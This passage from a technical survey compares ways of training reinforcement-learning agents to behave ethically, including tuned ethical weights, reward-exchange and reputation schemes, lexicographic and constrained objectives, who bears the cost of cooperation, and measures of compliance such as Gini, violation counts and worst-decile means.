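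Chance is a more immediate problem, because each weight gets only one training run. If the run at 2.5 fails by bad luck, the search moves to weights between 2.5 and 5 and never goes back below 2.5. If the run at 1.25 passes by good luck, the search can only settle on 1.25 or less. In both cases the final range is as narrow as after a correct search, so its width is no evidence that the answer is right. If each pass-or-fail result had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all six would be right only 53% of the time.

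In the minority search, the weight of 2.5 passed on the second test, and all four later tests failed. A threshold just below 2.5 would produce this pattern, but so would a lucky pass at 2.5 with the true threshold somewhere between 2.5 and 5. The agents trained afterwards at 2.5 support the first explanation, since their total ethical return was also within 4.0 of the reference. There is therefore fairly good evidence that both chosen weights work in this game, but weaker evidence that smaller weights do not, because each smaller weight failed in only one run. Five runs per weight would make the search more reliable but lengthen it to about 2.1 billion steps.

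The answer also depends on the tolerance. A gap of 4.0 is about 10% of the reference total in the minority environment and 14% in the majority one. With a stricter tolerance, the search could have rejected a weight of 2.5, since the agents trained at that weight fell short by 2.4. So 2.5 and 1.72 are only the smallest weights that met this tolerance among the candidates the search tried.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want agents to behave ethically in the resulting environment regardless of which learning algorithm other people use. They used versions of PPO for both the search and the final test, so the experiment does not show whether the weights work with very different algorithms.

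### When the rewards change scale

A weight found in this way is valid only for the rewards used in the search, for the same reason that a fixed penalty can fail when payoffs grow. At a weight of 2.5, the ethical bonus of 1.75 for a donation would no longer make up for the individual reward lost by donating if all individual rewards became ten times larger. Shrinking them to a tenth would have the same effect as raising the weight to 25 under the original rewards.

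Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that rescaling the ethical term does not change which equilibrium their method favours, because the method computes a new weight to match. But this result doesn't help when rewards drift after the designer has fixed the weight, for instance because a sensor wears out or demand rises.

DRIVE, the method that Altmann and colleagues propose for this problem, has no weight to set. Agents exchange information after every step:

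1. An agent whose step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward so far in the current batch of episodes, minus the reward it was sent.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest reply that it gave.

When one agent keeps exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, it sends 5, and the cooperator, whose average has fallen to 0, replies with −5. The two end up swapping payoffs, with 0 for the exploiter and 5 for the cooperator. Two cooperators reply with 0 and keep 3 each, and two defectors keep 1 each. These replies make cooperation dominant, because it yields 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 against a defector. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the replies by ten, and adding a constant to every payoff leaves them unchanged.

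The full swap happens only after the victim's average has fallen. If the agents have cooperated for a long time, the victim's average is still close to 3 and its reply is about −2. The first betrayal leaves the exploiter with about 3, almost what it would get by cooperating. In general, an agent that sends its reward and receives no messages ends up with a reward equal to its worst-off neighbour's average. The penalty therefore discourages repeated exploitation much more than a single betrayal.

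Altmann and colleagues trained each method 20 times in four environments: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two agents and with four, and Harvest with twelve. Rewards either grew steadily to five times their original size, decayed towards zero, rose in steps or oscillated. The first three changes had no significant effect on how well DRIVE agents learned to cooperate. When rewards oscillated, cooperation occasionally dipped as they came close to zero, then recovered. With constant rewards, DRIVE was about as good as the fixed-token method MATE and slightly worse in Harvest, so its advantage comes from coping with changing rewards.

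The result covers only changes that affect everyone equally. If only one agent's rewards doubled, DRIVE would treat the difference as exploitation. It could also penalise an efficient gatherer for earning more. It cannot replace a rule-based term, because it compares only rewards, not the kinds of act that produced them.

DRIVE also needs honest agents. A defector that never sends its reward keeps its 5, while its victim gets 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exchange adds nothing for two cooperators, so an agent free to choose would gain by staying silent, although Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent loses the benefits of the exchange. In the experiments, agents did not have this choice because the protocol was built into them.

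### Weighting by reputation

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scales the task reward by the agent's reputation instead of adding an ethical term to it. Each agent's reputation lies between 0 and 1, falls when the agent breaks a norm, and recovers while it complies. The method multiplies a positive task reward by the reputation, so an agent with a reputation of 0.5 gets half. It multiplies a negative reward by 2 minus the reputation, so the same agent's penalty is one and a half times as large. The weighting therefore changes from step to step with the agent's conduct.

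The method separates two kinds of norm. Safety and legal rules are strict, and if the agent chooses a forbidden action, the system carries out the nearest permitted one instead. Social norms, which a model learns from examples of behaviour, can be broken at the cost of reputation. After each step the update is:

new reputation = min( R + α(e^R − 1) + 0.001, score )

Here R is the current reputation. The score is 1 for full compliance and falls as the chosen action moves further from what the norms allow, reaching 0 at a distance of τ. The setting α controls forgiveness. A reputation of 0 returns to 1 after four compliant steps when α is 10, and after 45 when α is 0.1.

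In a small grid world, an agent loses 1 per step and gains 100 at the goal, and a social norm tells it to keep off the lawn. Varys and colleagues calculated the discounted return of three routes:

| α (steps to recover) | Worst route | Milder violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (4) | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 (5) | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 (8) | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 (9) | −8 | 27 | 67 |

With fast forgiveness, the agent can cross the lawn, restore its reputation and still collect nearly the full reward at the goal. When α is 1.2 or lower, keeping off the lawn is best. Lowering α doesn't change the return of routes without violations and never raises the return of other routes. So once compliance is optimal, it stays optimal at every lower α, a property that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues had to assume for their weights. Even when compliance is optimal, training can still fail by chance.

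Multiplication also keeps the order of the routes the same under some changes of scale. If every task reward becomes ten times larger, so does every route's return. But adding a constant to every reward can change the order, because HAVA treats positive and negative rewards differently.

Varys and colleagues also trained a simulated car to cross a busy junction, with a task reward that favoured speed. The simulated example drivers took 217 to 225 time steps. With α at 10 or 0.5, the car crossed in about 200 steps. With α at 0.1, it took about 225, and its speeds did not differ significantly from those of the example drivers (p = 0.42), although this does not prove that they are the same. Without the social norms, the car accelerated abruptly and crossed in about 150 steps. Without the strict rules, it drove through the junction without stopping.

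HAVA still requires the designer to set α and τ by hand, and Varys and colleagues tried several values of α before the car drove like the examples. They suggest that this tuning could be automated. Both experiments involved a single learning agent, so they do not show what happens when several agents learn together and one agent's violation changes the rewards available to the others.

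## What does ethical behaviour cost, and who pays?

In a social dilemma, training an agent on the combined reward can raise its individual return, even though the agent is no longer trained to maximise that return. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a large enough penalty on defection raises the return of two selfish learners from 1 to 3 each per round. They never incur the penalty because they never defect.

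When helping only moves reward from one agent to another, the helper's individual return must fall. In the Ethical Gathering Game, for example, an agent that gives away an apple has one fewer. A higher ethical weight raises the agent's combined reward but does not restore the individual return it lost.

Whether ethical behaviour lowers an agent's reward depends on the comparison. If both agents become ethical and switch from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, each gains 2, but each gives up the further 2 it could get by defecting alone. If only one agent has the ethical term, its reward falls from 1 under mutual defection to 0, while its selfish partner's rises from 1 to 5.

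Most cases of helping lie between these two, because the help costs the giver less than it is worth to the receiver. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent's payoff works out as:

payoff = 1 − (1 if it cooperates) + (3 if its partner cooperates)

Cooperating then lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. An agent does better than under mutual defection if others cooperate with it more than once for every three times it cooperates, so how much it loses by being ethical depends heavily on whom it plays with.

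### The trade-off frontier

For a single agent, the trade-off frontier shows how much individual return each gain in ethical return costs. Suppose an agent can choose between three policies:

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Combined return at weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4w |
| Altruistic | 0 | 10 | 10w |

None of these three policies dominates another, so all are on the frontier. But no weight w makes the compromise the best choice, because it beats the selfish policy only when w is above 1.5 and the altruistic policy only when w is below 2/3. As the designer raises w, the agent switches directly from the selfish policy to the altruistic one at w = 1.

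On a graph with one return on each axis, the compromise lies below the straight line joining the other two policies. A weighted sum can only select policies on the outer edge of the plotted points, called the convex hull. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the hull as the set of policies that are best under some choice of weights. If the compromise had returned 6 and 6, it would be on the hull, and any weight between 2/3 and 1.5 would select it.

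Trying more weights doesn't help when the frontier bends inwards like this. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested 11 weight settings on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine trades treasure value against travel time. The weighted sum struggled to find solutions on the inward-bending part of the frontier.

An agent that can randomise could instead flip a fair coin before each episode to choose between the selfish and altruistic policies. Its average returns would be 5 and 5, which dominate the compromise. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that the set of achievable average returns has no inward bends when policies can be random, so varying the reward weights can reach the whole frontier. With deterministic policies, varying the weights can miss part of it.

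Even then, the weight may not determine which policy to choose. At w = 1, the agent's combined return is 10 whether it uses a fair coin, a biased coin or no coin. Qiu and colleagues therefore prefer to minimise the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable return on each objective. With equal weights, the selfish and altruistic policies each fall short by 10 on one objective. The compromise falls short by 6 on both, and the fair coin by 5 on both.

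The coin flip is easier to justify mathematically than ethically. The agent is wholly selfish in half of the episodes, and those it harms in them gain nothing from its good conduct in the others. A group of agents would also need to share the same coin flip, since separate flips would sometimes pair altruists with selfish partners.

### Ranking ethics first

A designer can avoid weights by putting the objectives in order of priority, which researchers call lexicographic optimisation. With two objectives, the rule is:

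maximise individual return among the policies whose ethical return is at least (highest achievable ethical return − ε)

In the example, this selects the altruistic policy when ε is 0. When ε is 6, the compromise also qualifies, and this selects it because its individual return is higher.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that under a strict ranking, the agent will give up any amount of individual return for the slightest ethical gain. If a fourth policy had an individual return of 9 and an ethical return of 9.9, the agent would still choose the altruistic policy, losing 9 units of individual return to gain 0.1 units of ethical return. A larger ε prevents this, but then the designer is again setting a trade-off by hand.

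*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for such rankings. In its version of Q-learning, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each reward. It discards every action whose ethical value is more than a small tolerance below the best, then picks from the remaining actions by individual value. The paper proves that this finds the right policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. A designer generally can't know that gap in advance. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) is more critical of existing methods, describing them as heuristics that lack guarantees and sometimes fail to reach the goal.

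Skalse and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times in three environments, with safety ranked above the task. In a grid world with unsafe squares, their neural-network version of Q-learning was the safest algorithm but never earned any reward. In a pole-balancing task, two of their other algorithms reduced the safety cost more aggressively than the comparison algorithms and earned less reward as a result.

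The third environment was a busy road junction, where a car earned a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and incurred a safety cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as a driver acting at random, yet the cars learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, which is fair if the lower-priority task is harmless. Here that task was crossing the junction, and the cars got better at it without becoming any safer.

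### Capping expected violations

Another alternative is to state how many violations are acceptable. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, write this constraint as:

maximise expected individual return, subject to expected violations per episode ≤ d

To train the agent, they subtract λ from its reward for each violation and adjust λ after every update:

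λ ← λ + η × (recent average violations − d)

η is the step size, and λ stays between zero and a fixed maximum. With the cap d at 1, η at 0.1 and a recent average of 3 violations, λ rises by 0.2. It falls once the average drops below the cap. In effect, λ is an ethical weight that adjusts automatically, which helps with the scaling problem in the previous section. If all task rewards become ten times larger during training and violations increase, λ rises until the average meets the cap again or λ reaches its maximum.

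The cap applies only to the average, so a cap of 1 allows an agent to commit one violation in every episode, or ten in every tenth episode and none in the others. An agent already below the cap also has no incentive to commit fewer violations. To set the cap, the designer has to know what is achievable. Skalse and colleagues count not needing this knowledge as one of the main advantages of a ranking.

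The table shows which returns each rule selects in the three-policy example, first when the agent must pick one policy and then when it can randomise between them.

| Rule | One policy | Randomising allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w below 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Weighted sum, w above 1 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Ethics first, ε = 0 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Ethics first, ε = 6 | (4, 4) | (6, 4) |
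| Average ethical return of at least 4 | (4, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Smallest shortfall, equal weights | (4, 4) | (5, 5) |

Following the selfish policy in 60% of episodes and the altruistic one in 40% gives (6, 4). Ranking with ε = 6 and requiring an ethical return of 4 agree here only because the best achievable is 10. If it were 20, the ranking would require 14, while the fixed requirement would still be 4.

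The self-adjusting λ would have trouble finding the compromise, because the agent is still maximising a weighted sum at any moment. Some methods therefore combine weights with explicit constraints. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, C-MORL. It first trains several policies on fixed weights, then improves one objective at a time while constraints limit how far the others can fall.

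Singh and colleagues also propose a rule that judges each episode separately:

utility of an episode = gate × individual return − ρ × violations

The gate is close to 1 while the number of violations is within a budget and close to 0 once the number exceeds it. With a budget of one violation and ρ at 1, an episode with an individual return of 34 scores about 33 if it contains one violation and about −2 if it contains two. Good episodes can't make up for that loss, but an agent that has exceeded its budget has almost no reason to continue its task for the rest of the episode. In Craftax, a single-agent survival game, reducing violations to near zero lowered individual return by roughly 16% with every training method used.

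### Who pays in a mixed population

When several agents interact, one may lose payoff so that another gains. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied this in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, using groups of 16 agents and the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They kept the selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents from their earlier experiments and added an antisocial opposite for each of the four moral types. For example, the anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total payoff, and the aggressive agent earns a bonus whenever it defects.

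Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of every other type. In every episode, each agent saw the last move of the other 15, chose a partner and played one round with it. Tennant and colleagues trained each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes. These were the average outcomes for five of the populations:

| Majority type | Cooperation by the end | Lower payoff in each pair | Typical pattern |
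|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | About 70% | About 1.5 | Mutual cooperation |
| Kindness | About 70% | About 1.5 | Mutual cooperation |
| Deontological | About 60% | 0.5 to 1.0 | Defectors exploit cooperators |
| Equality | Below 60% | Among the highest | Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| Anti-utilitarian | Lowest of all nine | 0.5 to 1.0 | Mutual defection |

The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents learned to cooperate almost fully in every population. When one of these types has the majority, the three types together make up ten of the 16 agents, or 62.5%. Cooperation rates of 60% to 70% are close to what these ten agents alone would produce, so they are little evidence that the moral majority led other agents to cooperate.

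The selfish agents' behaviour confirms this. They defected most of the time in most populations. With a utilitarian majority, their cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Only a majority of equality agents had a lasting influence on them. In that population, the selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time, as did the equality agents. As in the two-player games, a selfish agent could exploit consistent cooperators.

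The deontological majority did worse than the utilitarian one because deontological agents mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which repeatedly defected against them. Tennant and colleagues trace this choice to the moral reward, since a deontological agent can avoid any risk of its penalty by choosing a partner that always defects.

Even an agent that had learned to cooperate faced this risk. Agents chose their move at random 5% of the time, so about 2.5% of their moves were accidental defections. A deontological agent lost 5 points of moral reward for each defection against a cooperator, an average of 0.125 points per round, but lost nothing for defecting against a constant defector. To avoid the 0.125-point loss, the agent played with a defector instead of a fellow cooperator. This reduced its game payoff from 3 to 0, while the defector got 4.

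Over the whole of training, prosocial agents generally earned less from the game than selfish and antisocial agents, and the deontological type earned the least. Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially high payoffs where the deontological type was in the majority. The anti-utilitarian agents earned these payoffs even though they tried to avoid deontological partners, whose cooperation raised the total payoff, because the deontological agents kept choosing them.

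### What an average hides

This transfer is barely visible in the average payoffs. In this game, the average per agent is 1 plus twice the cooperation rate, so it is 2.4 at 70% cooperation and 2.2 at 60%. Both are more than double the payoff when everyone defects. By this measure, a deontological majority looks only slightly worse than a utilitarian one.

In the following example, six of ten agents cooperate and four defect. In one case, cooperators play with cooperators and defectors with defectors. In the other, each defector plays with a cooperator.

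| | Like plays with like | Each defector has a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 60% | 60% |
| Average payoff, all agents | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Average payoff, cooperators | 3 | 1 |
| Average payoff, defectors | 1 | 4 |
| Lower payoff in each pair, averaged | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The two cases have the same cooperation rate and average payoff, but cooperators earn three times as much as defectors in one and a quarter as much in the other. The lower payoff in each pair reveals exploitation, and Tennant and colleagues were right to report it. Finding out which agent is being exploited, and whether it is the same one every time, also requires the return of each agent or type.

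Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that when a system serves many people, a reward based on their average preferences can neglect minorities. They suggest treating each person's interests as a separate objective and combining these with a function that favours the worse off. One option is the generalised Gini function, which sorts everyone's outcomes and gives the lowest ones the most weight. Another is Nash social welfare, which multiplies the n outcomes together and takes the nth root. In the example, Nash welfare is about 1.9 when agents play others of their own type and 0 when each defector has a victim, because a single outcome of 0 makes the product 0.

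### Balancing self-interest, total welfare and equality

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, try to spread the cost by giving each agent a goal with three parts:

own return + λᵤ × (average return of the group) − λₑ × (inequality)

They measure inequality at each step as the average squared distance between the agents' rewards and the group's average reward. In the main experiments, λᵤ is 1 and λₑ is 0.1. With the rewards of 8, 2 and 2 from an earlier example, the average is 4 and the inequality is 8. For that single step, the goal gives the richest agent 8 + 4 − 0.8 = 11.2, compared with 8 if all three agents earned 4. The richest agent would prefer equality only if λₑ were above 0.5. Like any step-by-step comparison without smoothing, the measure also counts turn-taking as inequality.

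Dong and colleagues combine the three parts through a penalty rather than by simply adding them to each agent's reward. In their Flexible-Participation Federation (FPF), a central system trains two shared policies, one for the group's average reward and one for equality. Each agent then trains on its own reward minus a penalty that grows as its neural network's parameters move away from those of the shared policies. This resembles the penalty, described in the first section, for departing from a virtuous template. Agents may decline to contribute to the federation, whereas the researchers' earlier method, D&F, required all of them to take part.

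A second version, Local Multi-Federation (LMF), has no central system. Agents exchange network parameters, or updates to them, within smaller groups. This protects their privacy better than FPF, which still trains its shared policies on all the agents' pooled experience.

The researchers compared these methods with a long list of others, including:

- **Self-interest only:** the independent learners IPPO and IDQN.
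- **Total welfare:** the same learners trained on the average reward, and MAPPO, which shares information between agents during training.
- **Fairness or social incentives:** FEN, two versions of SOTO, the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, and a reward for influencing other agents' actions.

In a comparison on three resource-sharing games (Job Scheduling, Matthew Effect and Manufacturing Plant), FPF and the purely selfish IPPO had the highest total returns, ahead of the fairness methods FEN and SOTO. Selfishness evidently did not reduce the total much in these games, so the gain from FPF has to come from equality. FPF was among the most equal methods in Matthew Effect and Manufacturing Plant, but SOTO and learners trained on the average reward were more equal in Job Scheduling. In the comparison of the three federation methods, the mandatory D&F had the highest total, LMF with all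 agents taking part came close, and FPF with half of them taking part was behind.

In Cleanup and Harvest, with three and five agents, FPF and LMF had higher totals than the social-incentive methods in the main comparison, and their equality was similar to that of D&F. Selfishness is harmful in these games, so the results are better evidence that the method solves a dilemma, but the main text presents them as charts without giving the number of training runs.

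Agents outside the federation earned less than members in all three resource-sharing games, and Dong and colleagues conclude that opting out reduces an agent's individual return. If so, the ethical agents would not be the ones who lose out, unlike Tennant and colleagues' deontological agents. But Dong and colleagues compared members with non-members when half the agents took part. This does not show that one agent would lose by leaving a federation that everyone else had joined, which is when free riding is most tempting. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a way to measure how far others can exploit the members.

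### Should ethical conduct cost the agent anything?

Some people would say that behaviour is truly ethical only if the agent gives something up. Kant cared about the motive rather than the loss, and denied moral worth to a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business. But motives are easiest to tell apart when duty and profit conflict. Likewise, a selfish learning agent will cooperate when cooperation earns it the most reward, so we can't tell from that cooperation what it will do when defection earns more.

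This is a good reason to test agents in situations where ethical conduct requires sacrifice, but a poor reason to make sacrifice a design goal. Tennant and colleagues' deontological agents sacrificed more than any other type, and the main beneficiaries were agents rewarded for aggression or for reducing the group's total payoff, so the size of an agent's sacrifice doesn't show how much good it does. Aristotle thought that a good person takes pleasure in acting well, which is closer to an agent whose ethical term has removed the incentive to act otherwise.

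Designers also have a practical reason to keep ethical agents from regularly earning less than their competitors, since owners would otherwise have an incentive to lower the ethical weight or switch it off. Designers can do this by changing the situation as well as the agent, for instance by letting agents refuse partners that defect, or by sharing the gains from cooperation among those who made them possible.

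Changes meant to make cooperation worthwhile for an agent have to increase its individual return from cooperating. A large enough ethical weight gives ethical behaviour the higher combined reward, but the ethical part of that reward exists only as a training signal. If a delivery robot stops to help, its owner still has a late delivery. An agent that behaves well only because it is compensated may also stop behaving well when the compensation ends, so tests in which cooperation lowers the agent's individual return remain necessary even after a designer has made cooperation worthwhile.

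In a social dilemma, the case for removing the loss from ethical behaviour is strong, because cooperation creates a surplus that can leave every agent better off than mutual defection would. A pure transfer creates no surplus, so the designer can only decide how to divide the loss, for example by having the agents with the most to spare give first.

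## How is compliance measured?

Compliance is how far an agent's conduct or its results meet the stated ethical requirement. Researchers need to measure it because comparing what agents give up to behave ethically is only fair if the agents behave equally ethically. The ethical return is the easiest measure to report because training already produces it.

### Why the ethical return is not enough

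An agent's ethical return shows how well it has learned to earn reward from the ethical term. If the term has a flaw, exploiting the flaw may earn more than behaving well. The agent described earlier that drops litter to pick it up again would have a high ethical return. To detect this, a researcher has to measure something that was not used in training, such as how much litter remains at the end of the episode.

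Summing ethical rewards can hide violations even when the reward term is sound. In the Ethical Gathering Game, donating a surplus apple earns a reward of 0.7, and taking an apple without need carries a penalty of 1. An agent that makes ten donations and takes seven apples it doesn't need has an undiscounted ethical return of zero, the same as an agent that does neither.

Measures of welfare are misleading if they include the added prosocial term. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma and each receives its own reward plus the other's. If one exploits the other, their individual rewards are 5 and 0, but their combined rewards are 5 and 5, which looks equal. Raising the weight on the prosocial term would also increase the total combined reward, even if behaviour didn't change. Welfare must therefore be measured from individual rewards alone, or from a physical quantity such as food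 eaten.

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) measure compliance using physical quantities. Four agents gather berries in a community garden where some plots are richer than others, and they can throw berries to one another. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it can live on its health and the berries it carries. The ethical agents, called RAWL·E, gain 0.4 for improving the well-being of the worst-off agent and lose 0.4 for passing up a chance to do so. The researchers cut these agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8 so that they would not simply receive more reward.

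| Average over 2,000 episodes | Standard learners | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The gains in well-being were statistically significant, but those in berries eaten were not. The ethical term rewards well-being, which an agent can raise by carrying berries that nobody eats. The evidence that the poorest agents ate more is therefore weak. Inequality did fall significantly on both measures.

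### Cooperation rates and violation counts

The cooperation rate is easy to calculate when each agent either cooperates or defects. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), for example, reports the fraction of cooperators in the population, alongside average resources and inequality. But cooperation is not the same as compliance. Tennant and colleagues' language model with a penalty for betrayal cooperated only about half the time but rarely broke its rule. Their utilitarian model failed to follow its own principle despite its high cooperation rate.

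Counting violations measures compliance with a rule directly, but it leaves out good acts that the agent fails to perform. An agent that stands still breaks no prohibitions. The count also depends on how long the agent is active, since one that dies early has less time to commit violations. Unless the researcher also measures severity, a trivial breach counts as much as a disastrous one.

### Equality, minimum welfare and survival

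Equality is usually measured with the Gini coefficient, which Hughes and colleagues subtract from one. The coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences in returns over all ordered pairs of agents, divided by 2N times the total return. If four agents have returns of 2, 2, 2 and 6, the differences add up to 24 and the total is 12, so the Gini is 24/96, or 0.25. Returns of 0, 4, 4 and 4 give the same total and the same Gini, even though one agent gets nothing.

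The Gini also doesn't measure how much there is to share. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studied groups of four people who received resources from a common pool and chose how much to put back. When a fixed rule gave everyone equal shares, the Gini was only about 0.1, but just 5% of groups still had all four players active in the final round. A planner trained by reinforcement learning produced far more wealth, with a Gini slightly above 0.2. Because people who all have next to nothing are nearly equal, the equal-shares rule would rank higher by the Gini alone, even though the pool usually collapsed under it.

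Negative returns can make the Gini index meaningless. For example, returns of 3, −1 and −1 give a value of 2.67, although the index should not exceed 1. This is another reason to exclude the ethical term's penalties from the calculation.

The lowest individual return shows whether any agent was left with nothing, but not how the other agents did. For example, returns of 2, 2, 2 and 6 have the same minimum as 2, 5, 5 and 5. A high total can also hide large differences between agents. In Woodgate and Ajmeri's utilitarian society, the richest agent finished with 42.9 berries on average and the poorest with 1.96.

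Survival is a clear standard, but it stops being informative once nearly every agent survives. In the RAWL·E experiment, episodes lasted at most 50 steps, and RAWL·E societies survived for 48.19 steps on average, compared with 47.36 for the standard learners. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many episodes, but Woodgate and colleagues class its size as negligible. Survival also doesn't capture hardship along the way, such as that of the inefficient agent in the Ethical Gathering Game.

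Because each of these measures is incomplete, researchers often report several. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) proposes four: total reward, equality, "sustainability" (the average time at which agents collect rewards) and "peace" (the share of time that agents are not disabled by another agent's beam). These can still mislead individually. For example, a group that collects only one reward, near the end of an episode, scores very well on sustainability. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a study of language-model agents sharing a resource, adds how long the resource lasts and what percentage of actions exceed a sustainable level.

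### Similarity to human choices

A researcher can compare agents with people instead of writing a rule. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) uses human behaviour data to identify ethically relevant moves and rewards the agent accordingly. Chaput and colleagues object that people sometimes drive too fast or act out of spite, so someone has to check whether the data are a suitable ethical standard.

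Measuring similarity to the human data would also give a lower score to an agent that behaves better than people do. In the ethics-shaping experiments, for example, the trained agents outperformed the human policies at positive acts such as saving people.

Another option is to have people judge choices instead of making them. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games with thousands of annotated scenarios involving ethical decisions. The result then depends on the annotators' judgement, which may be no more reliable than the human behaviour in a dataset. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead drew on psychology and philosophy to build the test dilemmas in *MoralityGym*. They found that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning had important limitations on these dilemmas.

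### Four ways to train one agent

The Craftax study by Singh and colleagues, from August 2026, gives the most detailed comparison of average and worst-case compliance. It is a single-agent study, so it doesn't show how the methods work when agents affect one another. The agent gathers resources and fights creatures to survive, and faces one of three dilemmas:

| Dilemma | Temptation | Violation |
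|---|---|---|
| No Killing | Cows, bats and snails are easy food | Killing a harmless creature |
| Sustainability | Wood is valuable | Each unit taken beyond 8 per episode |
| Proportional Force | Hunting clears the area of threats | Killing a hostile creature more than 5 tiles away |

The researchers trained agents with four methods, each with three random seeds per setting:

| Method | Settings | Training runs |
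|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 10 per violation | Episode ends at the first violation, at the fourth, or never; plus agents with no penalty | 30 |
| Weighted sum | Five weights from 0.1 to 10 | 45 |
| Cap on average violations | 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 per episode | 36 |
| Utility of each episode | Zero tolerance, a learned version, and budgets of 1, 2 or 4 violations | 36 |
| Control experiments | Changes to what the agent observes or to discounting | 36 |

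These add up to 183 runs. The previous section describes the cap and the per-episode utility. With the per-episode utility, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility since the previous step, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode, though only exactly when there is no discounting. The agent also observes its running totals, because whether another violation is acceptable depends on how many it has already committed.

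Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in the same environment, with a detector that counts violations but never changes the reward or ends the episode. This matters because an agent whose training episodes end at the first violation cannot commit a second one in them, even if it otherwise would. The detector also counts every kill, whereas Craftax's achievement records count each type of creature only once per episode, so an agent that killed nine cows would appear to have killed one.

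All four methods performed about equally on average return and average violations. In No Killing, the agent with no penalty had a return of 37.05 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Reducing violations almost to zero lowered return by about the same amount for every method, the roughly 16% mentioned earlier. Singh and colleagues expected the methods to share this trade-off frontier because weighted sums can reach any point on a frontier of averages. If one method had appeared to beat the frontier, that would suggest the researchers had tuned the others badly.

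### Judging an average or judging each episode

Let G be the pair of numbers that describes one episode, its individual return and its ethical return. Let u be a utility function that turns the pair into one number, and E the average over episodes. There are two ways to combine them:

judging the average: u(E[G])

judging each episode: E[u(G)]

Suppose every episode has an individual return of 30, and u equals that return if there is at most one violation and zero otherwise. The previous section described two agents that both meet a cap of 1, one committing one violation in every episode and the other committing ten in every tenth episode. Applying u to the averages over episodes gives both agents a score of 30. Applying u to each episode and then averaging gives the first agent 30 and the second 27, because the second gets zero in every tenth episode.

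A weighted sum gives both agents the same score whether the researcher averages first or last. With a penalty of 2 per violation, both score 28. The order matters only under a non-linear rule, such as one with a budget.

In No Killing, Singh and colleagues compared three agents with similar returns, using about 2,400 evaluation episodes for each. The worst-decile mean is the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes.

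| Training method | Return | Episodes with two or more kills | Worst-decile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1 in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average capped at 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last column follows almost entirely from the one before it. For the agent with a per-episode budget, the worst 10% of episodes consist of the 0.4% with two kills and another 9.6% with one:

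(0.4 × 2 + 9.6 × 1) / 10 = 1.04

The same calculation for the capped agent gives (1.3 × 2 + 8.7 × 1) / 10 = 1.13. A few of its episodes had three kills, which accounts for the reported 1.14. The weighted-sum agent made two kills in 12.1% of episodes and three or more in 1.7%, so the estimate is (1.7 × 3 + 8.3 × 2) / 10 = 2.17. Episodes with more than three kills would explain the remaining 0.03.

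The first two agents therefore went over budget in about 10 and 31 episodes respectively, out of some 2,400. The difference favours the per-episode method, but it is uncertain with three seeds, and both agents rarely killed more than once.

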